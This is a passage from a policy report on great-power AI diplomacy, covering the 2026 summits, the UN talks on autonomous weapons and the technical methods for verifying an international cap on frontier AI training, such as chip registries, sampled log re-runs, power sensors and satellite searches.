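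The declaration does not mention AI, although Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, reported that the leaders had also pledged closer cooperation on it. Trump said he had discussed AI guardrails with Xi, whom he met separately that day.

The three governments published the declaration in nearly the same words, differing mainly in the order of the names (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The three-party meeting thus produced an agreed document, which the two-party talks on military AI on the same day did not. But the leaders could agree on it quickly because it committed them to so little. It sets no date or format for the nuclear dialogue, and Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

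The sentence on nuclear war was also old. President Ronald Reagan used it in 1984, and the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it jointly in Geneva the next year. In January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain and France joined the United States, Russia and China in repeating it. Their statement, which Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* reproduces in Spanish, went further than the one from Shenzhen. The five recalled their treaty duty to negotiate on disarmament in good faith and said they intended to strengthen their national safeguards against the unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons.

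The three leaders could have added the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi approved in Lima in 2024. This would have extended the clearest US–China commitment on AI to Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Nothing published about the summit shows that anyone proposed it.

Xi called for regular high-level exchanges, open channels of communication and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises among the three powers, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The declaration leaves this out, though Foreign Minister Wang Yi said afterwards that the three would keep coordinating at working level. Xi's proposal was about crises in general, but it might eventually be useful for AI. However, if the three governments used such a mechanism for AI, an American warning about a flaw in a widely used model might reach Moscow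 as well as Beijing, and Russian hackers could exploit the flaw before anyone repaired it.

China's position on nuclear weapons shows another difficulty with talks among three unequal parties. Trump wants a treaty that limits the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* explains that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and that Beijing insists they make large cuts before it accepts any limit. In AI, Russia is the weakest of the three. It would have little to lose from a cap on frontier training and could demand political concessions in return for its consent, so Washington and Beijing have a good reason to negotiate such a cap without Moscow.

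Financial Express' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum* reports that smaller Asia-Pacific countries worried the three powers would overlook their interests. The declaration gave them some reason to worry. The International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, is one of the few bodies that may hold a great power's officials to account for what they do to a weaker country. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). The leaders also discussed the war in Ukraine without Ukraine present, and American allies complained about their own absence.

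This resentment could make an agreement on AI harder to carry out. If the United States and China capped training runs, for example, they would need Malaysia and Indonesia, where Chinese companies rent chips, to report large runs on their territory. Those two governments might see little reason to enforce a rule they had no part in writing.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties, and its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that all the others accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as countries that had repeatedly used this rule to stop negotiations on a binding treaty.

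The parties hold a Review Conference every five years. The December 2021 conference failed to open negotiations because Russia, the United States and others resisted, and it returned the subject to a group of government experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). "Instrument" could mean a treaty or a set of guidelines. In September 2026 the experts finished a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states that wanted to move to negotiations by then.

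The next Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and stalled at once. Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The observers included the European Union, and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* had reported before the opening that Russia wanted to stop it from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. A dispute about Ukraine therefore held up talks about AI, much as American arms sales to Taiwan had ended the US–China nuclear consultations in 2024. But in Geneva, the dispute between a few members delayed all 128 of them by several days.

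Delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons spent much of the week behind closed doors and continued past the Friday deadline, with one long huddle around the Russian representative. A draft at that stage proposed negotiations on a framework protocol that would essentially restate how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

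On 21 November 2026, the parties settled for giving the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). This is a small advance on 2023, because the experts now have to write the instrument. But the parties must also approve the result by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a binding one in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but granted that others might see the glass as half empty (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

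The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to non-binding guidelines, but accepted a shorter one that left the legal status of the outcome open. China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described to Excélsior as calculated ambiguity. While Russia blocks a treaty, China can express sympathy for one without risk of being bound by it.

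Washington may have benefited from Russian obstruction too. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, adds that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, looked for a text everyone could accept. These accounts are compatible, because a delegation that dislikes a treaty has no need to fight it while another delegation does.

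The reports disagree about whether France and Germany supported a binding law. Antena 3 lists both among the arms-producing countries that opposed one, while International Business Times UK lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating one. Excélsior reports only that France had joined 50 states in calling human control over the use of force urgent, which a government could do while still preferring guidelines to a binding law.

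According to Antena 3, the United States also said in Geneva that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week. This supports Bessent's account of what the two leaders talked about, but not his claim that they agreed. It also shows that a government can point to two-party talks while resisting a rule for all countries.

States can sometimes reach agreement under the consensus rule. The CCW parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, when few armies depended on them. Since the mid-1990s they have adopted one more protocol, in 2003. It deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions and does not restrict a new weapon. Autonomous weapons are harder to agree on than lasers because several members already use drones with some autonomy in war and expect to need more autonomy.

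### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides most questions by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its disarmament resolutions are not binding. On 1 December 2025 it adopted three resolutions on military AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions* records the votes. In October 2026 the First Committee, where all members debate disarmament before the Assembly votes, approved another resolution, on autonomous weapons.

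| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI and international security, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications, December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Against | Did not oppose |
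| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, October 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Against | Abstained |

In the third vote, the United States, Britain and France opposed a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, despite their own pledge of human control. But the resolution covered the whole communications system as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it described human control as a measure pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons. A government could accept the principle of human control and reject both additions. A vote against a resolution therefore does not prove that a state would refuse a narrower promise in private talks.

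The October vote helped supporters of a treaty show how isolated its opponents were. Only Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted with the United States and Russia. Three weeks later in Geneva, the same majority could not get a mandate for a treaty.

States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, without the countries that refuse. Officials from 96 countries attended the UN General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch. Coalitions of willing states wrote the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, neither of which the United States, Russia or China has joined. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons among willing states would face the same problem, since members with a hostile neighbour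 outside it would be the first to want the weapons back.

### Voluntary declarations

In another kind of wide forum, the hosts write a declaration and each state decides whether to endorse it, so no state has a veto. The main examples for military AI are the conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. At the first conference, 60 countries including the United States and China endorsed a statement, according to Computer Sweden's *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat*. The hosts had not invited Russia. A separate series of summits on AI in general began at Bletchley Park in England later that year.

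| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | No |
| AI summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 states and the European Union | Yes | Yes |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 states and organisations | No | Yes |
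| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 states and organisations | Yes | Yes |

The texts that both powers endorsed were general. Critics of the Hague statement pointed out that it did not address AI-guided drones or the danger that AI might escalate a conflict. The A Coruña text was more specific, affirming human responsibility for weapons that use AI and calling for clear chains of command, and neither power endorsed it. This does not prove that they rejected it because of the detail, because there are only a few texts to compare, and relations among the powers and the government in Washington also changed between the meetings.

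The United States issued its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to test military AI carefully and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, most of them American allies and partners, but neither China nor Russia had. The first version also called for human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons, but Washington removed that passage from the final version, published in November 2023. A year later in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on a similar but narrower sentence, so the two rivals jointly committed to something that a much wider and friendlier group had left out.

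### Bodies for advice and discussion

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who assess the evidence on risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss policy. The resolution set its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but it voted on the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. American officials have said they reject the governance of AI by international bodies.

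A scientific panel could still help two rivals who do not trust each other's experts. If it reported how often AI agents act against instructions, for instance, neither side would have to accept the other's figures. To be useful, the panel would need evidence from the American companies with the most capable models, which it has no power to demand.

China has proposed another body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in Shanghai in July 2025 and suggested basing it there. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. It could win China support among governments that use China's open-weight models. But it would do little to restrain frontier development unless the United States joined, and the United States is unlikely to join an organisation that China founded and hosts.

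Unlike the General Assembly, the UN Security Council can adopt decisions that bind all member states. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia. The Council cannot adopt a binding decision on AI without the agreement of these three powers, but if they agreed on a limit, a resolution could extend it to every other country within days. The Council's briefing on AI in September 2026 could inform governments but did not bind them.

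### Starting with two and widening later

Rivals can change formats during a negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the central bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, then presented identical drafts to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. The states without nuclear weapons then won changes, including an article that obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, but China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992.

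Washington and Beijing could do the same with a limit on the release of dangerous models. They would settle the terms first, then take the text to the other countries with capable developers, such as France, Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Those countries would probably ask for something in return, perhaps access to the closed models or to computing power. A developer elsewhere could publish a dangerous model before the talks widen, but that risk is modest for now because nearly all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

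A limit on autonomous weapons needs the wider group sooner, because such weapons are most likely to be used in a war between other countries. Even so, a US–China understanding would change the talks in Geneva. Russia would find it harder to block a text that both other powers supported, and China would have to decide whether conditions had matured.

### What unofficial talks contribute

Experts who take part in unofficial talks may brief officials at home, publish a text that negotiators can borrow, or later join the government. Their influence is hard to measure because officials rarely say where they got an idea, and several groups may propose the same thing at once. The best evidence is a document in which a government adopts a specific proposal soon after the experts made it.

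For example, at a conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists of the Pugwash movement proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests without resident foreign inspectors. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering to accept a few such stations on Soviet soil. The two governments were now discussing the scientists' idea, but they still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so their test ban of 1963 left out underground tests.

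The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings of leading Chinese and Western scientists that began in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao endorsed a list of red lines, one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. At a later meeting in Venice, participants asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. Prominent Chinese and Western experts have therefore agreed on limits much stricter than any their governments have accepted. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the Venice proposal, but no public document connects the two, and many others had suggested a hotline.

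The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS have run a more private dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Their experts have discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never strike and how people should supervise such weapons. They have also worked on a common glossary, which is the dialogue's most tangible product. The two governments' September texts give the technology different names, so the governments have evidently not relied on the glossary for the most basic term.

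The Lima statement has a well-documented official origin in Washington's earlier public requests. Supporters of unofficial dialogues sometimes credit them with the statement, and the subjects do overlap. It is plausible that these talks made it easier for Beijing to agree, but nobody has yet published evidence that would confirm it.

These unofficial meetings can also let the two sides keep talking when official talks stop. In 2024, with no formal nuclear negotiations in prospect, Chinese academics told American scholars and retired officials that China's nuclear policies had not changed and that Western assessments were "exaggerations", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Americans learned little beyond Beijing's public position. Unofficial meetings are most useful when participants can depart from their government's position,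 but Chinese experts who need official approval to attend may not be free to do so.

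## Checking that the other side complies

The arrangements that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 include no means of verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). A promise to exchange views hardly needs them, but a cap on training runs would, because each government would want to know what the other's computers were doing, including any undisclosed ones. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more of the risks that cross their borders.

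Checking a cap on training involves six tasks.

| Task | Main methods | Readiness at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declare sites and chips | List of data centres, registry of chips by serial number | Governments could begin at once |
| Confirm the declaration | Visits, manufacturers' records, satellite images | Available, if both sides admit inspectors |
| Monitor declared activity | Training records that inspectors can re-run, sensors, network taps | Designs and laboratory tests |
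| Search for undeclared activity | Satellites, power data, spying, interviews, protected reporting by staff | Useful for large sites, weak for small ones |
| Judge the evidence | Requests for explanation, extra visits, a joint commission | Familiar from nuclear treaties |
| Respond | Suspension, sanctions, resumed development | Depends on political will |

### Declaring sites and chips, and confirming the list

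Most plans for verifying limits on AI development rely on counting chips, because chips are harder to hide than data or algorithms. Data and algorithms fit on a disk, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of power. Many later studies build on the design in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which is named after a language model. Under this design, governments track who owns the chips, and inspectors examine a random sample of them for traces of forbidden training.

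A declaration would list every data centre above an agreed size, with its address, its owner and the serial numbers of its chips. The other side could check the list against manufacturers' records, because few companies make the essential parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. For chips made in China, the records would come from Chinese companies such as Huawei, so American inspectors would probably ask to visit the factories too.

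Finding out who bought a chip is easier than finding out where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it found the buildings that house them for only 15 per cent. It had looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. An honest Chinese declaration might have to include chips that companies had smuggled past American export controls, so Washington might need to offer an amnesty to get one.

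The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how two rivals can confirm each other's declarations. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors checked the lists on site in the summer of 1988. By the deadline of June 1991, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, and each had sent inspectors to watch the other. The treaty also allowed each side to make 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five.

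American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years to check what came out of it. The factory made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that inspectors in the field could tell the two apart with a neutron detector because the missiles carried different warheads.

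The equivalent of a baseline inspection for chips would be fairly simple. In Shavit's design, an inspector confirms the serial number, reads the chip's stored log and looks for signs of tampering. A company that does not want foreigners in its data centre could send the chips chosen for inspection to a neutral site. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the hardware needs to be tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. A state with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, but a good seal would show that someone had tried.

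### Monitoring declared activity

Destroying a missile removes it permanently, but a company could use a chip for forbidden training the day after inspectors count it. Nuclear inspectors can tell fuel for power stations from material for bombs by measuring how far the uranium has been enriched. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), forbidden computation in a data centre leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from permitted computation.

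Shavit proposes having the chips keep a record. At random moments, each chip's built-in software saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory and computes a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the copy. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, they ask for the transcript of the training that produced it, re-run parts of that training and check that the results match. A developer would struggle to invent a different transcript that led to the same results.

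Re-running all of the training would take as much computing power as the original, so inspectors would re-run only a sample. Suppose that 1 per cent of the segments in a company's log are false and inspectors choose 300 segments at random. The chance that all 300 are accurate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 95 per cent. That chance hardly depends on the length of the log, but it depends heavily on the share of false segments. If only 0.1 per cent are false, it falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors would have to re-run about 3,000 segments to bring it back to 95 per cent.

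The 95 per cent figure holds only if the company hands over fingerprints of its whole log before it learns which segments the inspectors will choose, and if a re-run always exposes a false segment. If re-runs exposed false segments only half the time, the figure would fall to 78 per cent. Honest segments can fail too, because the same computation does not always give exactly the same result on different hardware. If one honest segment in a thousand failed, an innocent company would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 segments.

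The 95 per cent figure also does not apply to undeclared sites. Inspectors draw their sample from a log that the company supplied, so they cannot choose work from a data centre that the company left out.

Shavit uses similar reasoning to work out how many chips inspectors must examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/aTC)(1 − e^(−fM)))] × M/T

Here s is the number of chips and p is the desired chance of detection. H is the limit on computation, a is how much one chip computes in a day, and C is the number of chips in existence. T is the length of the training run in days, M is the length of the monitoring period in days, and f is the average number of copies each chip saves per day. H/aTC is thus the share of all chips that the forbidden run needs, and 1 − e^(−fM) is the chance that a chip saved at least one copy during the monitoring period. The guarantee covers only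 runs at least twice the size of the limit, because copies saved during the permitted part of a run are not evidence of a violation.

Shavit estimates how many inspectors it would take to enforce a limit of about 10²⁵ operations per training run in a world with 10 million chips. A month-long run of that size would occupy about 1,270 chips, or one in 7,900. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021.

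The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on the limit. With today's 20 million chips and Shavit's other assumptions, a limit set at Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4 would require about 9 inspectors, while one set at its estimate for Kimi K2.5, which scores almost the same, would require about 800. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, checking a limit meant to restrain capability takes more inspectors.

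### Checking records without reading them

To protect companies' secrets, inspectors need a way to test a record without seeing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that the two sides build and guard together. A developer would hand over digital fingerprints of its data, code and models as it worked. Later it would load the originals into the shared data centre, where the computers would check that they matched the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and report only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that such tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. The shared data centre would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy only if both sides trusted the security of its computers.

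UK AISI has used security features in existing chips to run confidential tests with Anthropic. But in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that capable hackers could break the current versions of these features.

Researchers describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on features inside the chips, another on network taps that intercept the data passing between chips, and another on sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, through protected reporting by staff, interviews, and national intelligence. If three independent layers each caught 60 per cent of violations, together they would catch about 94 per cent. The figure would be lower if the same trick defeated more than one of them.

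Network taps are still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data that go into and out of a group of AI computers. The recordings would be raw evidence of how a company used its chips, and inspectors would still have to work out whether that use was allowed. The method does not address undeclared computers.

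Power sensors have had a promising laboratory test. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model learned only what permitted work and idleness looked like, and flagged anything else. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes in which Kimpson had hidden training among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

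At the same rate, a large data centre with 100,000 chips and a sensor on each would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. That is too many, though inspectors could reduce the number by requiring alarms from many chips at once. The test model was also thousands of times smaller than the largest frontier models. A more serious weakness is that inspectors have to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that if the operator corrupts this recording, the monitor can miss hidden training while raising no alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would not know that it had failed.

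### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues give the most optimistic timeline. They think engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, and that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years. New features inside chips would take longer, because designers would have to add them, both sides would have to trust them, and companies would have to replace much of their existing hardware.

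Baker and colleagues see plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around both the chip features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. The strongest network taps would require companies to redesign the hardware next to the chips. Ansari assessed 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a meter inside each chip that counts its computations, and another four years before enough chips have it, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

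These estimates differ partly because the studies use different standards of readiness. A company might build a working power sensor in a few months, but a negotiator needs one that still works after a hostile government's engineers have studied it. Costs are even less certain than dates. Shavit's estimate covers inspectors but not new hardware, and Harack and colleagues leave open the cost of installing their network equipment at scale. A first agreement on training would therefore have to rely mainly on declarations, visits and human sources, and add sensors as engineers proved that they worked.

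### Searching for undeclared activity

A government that decides to cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching false records but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, a cheater would build the data centre. That 30 per cent risk is well below the 50 per cent needed to deter cheating in the earlier worked example.

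Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail. They measure sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a 2,000-square-metre building. A site with 1,000 needs no more cooling than a hotel or a hospital, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. They cite an automated test in which satellite images revealed every data centre above 10 megawatts but none of the four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

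Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could be using existing satellites to look for AI data centres in under a year, but they doubt that the images can be used to tell AI data centres from other kinds. Electricity records have a similar limitation, because hundreds of ordinary data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, and so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

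If a site ran its chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform the computation needed to train Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days. A site with 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, would need less than six months. Training Grok 4 would take the larger site about four years. Satellites can therefore help to enforce a cap on training compute near the level of the largest American models, but not one low enough to stop a model like Kimi K2.5. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and the lower limits would be very difficult to enforce against a state that wanted to cheat.

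Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if a government deliberately hid it. In about five months, a site at the upper end of that range could perform as much computation as was used to train Grok 4.

People who work at a secret site may reveal what satellites miss, but this can take a long time, as the history of the Biological Weapons Convention shows. The treaty came into force in 1975 and banned developing or possessing biological weapons, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

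Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but they learned the scale of its weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The programme had employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior scientist had exposed it to the West in the convention's first 14 years. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. States later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no such system.

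Under protected reporting, an employee who knew of a breach could tell inspectors in confidence, with legal protection. Baker and colleagues count this as a full layer of verification because it is simple and governments could start it soon, but they acknowledge that its effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues consider human sources too unreliable to support an agreement alone. The Soviet case supports their view, at least for a closed society where an informer risks prison or worse. Protected reporting would probably reveal more about American companies than about Chinese ones, which could make it attractive to Beijing and unwelcome in Washington.

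### Judging the evidence

An alarm does not prove a violation. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that China is cheating, and a sensor raises the alarm for 80 per cent of cheaters and 10 per cent of honest states. After one alarm, the chance that China is cheating is only about 30 per cent, because China was much more likely to be honest to begin with. A second, independent and equally reliable sign would raise it to 77 per cent.

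Two governments that start with different levels of suspicion can therefore reasonably disagree about the same alarm. If Washington's suspicion had started at 30 per cent instead of 5, one alarm would have raised it to 77. Agreeing beforehand on how to respond to an alarm would leave less room for such disputes. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe steps: asking for an explanation, investigating a particular site, demanding closer monitoring, asking for a temporary shutdown of the computers in question, and imposing partial penalties.

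After a violation, someone also has to decide whom to blame. A company may have broken the limit without its government's knowledge, or a foreign customer may have misled the company that rented out the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties require cloud companies to report violations on their computers and governments to report violations on their territory. Reporting a violation would then make a government look innocent, while it would look complicit if it should have known and kept silent.

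### Responding to a violation

Verification can end before the agreement does, as it did under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The treaty came into force in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten of these could take place at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

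The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. In January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia had probably been within the warhead limit at the end of 2024 but might have slightly exceeded it earlier that year. The treaty expired in February 2026.

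Without inspections, the United States could still count Russian launchers by satellite, as it had under SALT I, and was uncertain mainly about the warheads. Losing inspections would harm an AI agreement more, because satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing.

The end of the INF Treaty shows how slowly a government may respond to a suspected violation. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States did not leave the treaty until 2019.

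A five-year delay would be useless if a rival could overtake in months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which a leader and a follower six months behind both pause AI development but keep adding chips. The extra chips would let a cheater advance faster, so each side would have less and less time to respond to cheating. A follower that began secret work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, while one that began two years into it would need 5.7 months.

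In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost once that time falls below about 6.9 months, because deterring a breach would take more monitoring than both sides were willing to pay for. The agreement reaches this point after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes agreement impossible from the start. Gan took the inputs from a scenario or assumed them, so these dates are not reliable enough to plan around. The model also leaves out the secrets that inspection reveals. Still, timing is a real difficulty for the slower hardware methods. On the estimate that Ansari cites, meters inside chips would be in wide use years after such an agreement had stopped working. A pause would last longer if it also limited purchases of new chips, and inspectors could check those purchases through the manufacturers.

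### Why limits on military use are harder to check

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI in weapons as very limited today and still limited after the same effort.

One reason is that the methods Baker and colleagues studied apply to work that takes thousands of chips several months, while a weapon can find targets with a small model on a single chip. The weapon's computer also moves with it, often to places that no army would show a foreigner. Inspectors would have to examine a drone's code to be sure of what it would do in battle, and from the code they would learn how to defeat the drone.

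Engineers might build a checking device into the drone. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss this idea but warn that a state could stop the verification at any moment. They think the arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. That may work in peacetime, but in a war, when the limit would matter most, each side would have strong reasons to switch the devices off. A country under attack would probably not wait to find out whether its enemy had done so.

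The understanding on human control that Bessent described after Shenzhen is even harder to verify. If the parties kept the approval records that the tighter clause would require, inspectors could sample them using the same arithmetic as for training logs. But approval records are easier to fake, because they only have to contain a name and a time, while a training record fails the test if it doesn't reproduce a particular model.

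Each government could give the other a daily digital fingerprint of its approval records, so that neither could alter them without detection once a dispute had begun. This would use existing technology and reveal nothing about the targets. It would not show whether an approval had been careless.

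## Setting up a channel for warning a rival of AI incidents

An incident channel requires fewer concessions from the two governments than a limit on training or weapons, because neither has to admit inspectors or give up anything it wants to build. But a warning helps only if it arrives in time and the other government believes it. Both depend on arrangements the governments have to make before an incident.

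### What has to exist before a warning

| Needed beforehand | Purpose | Public by early December 2026 |
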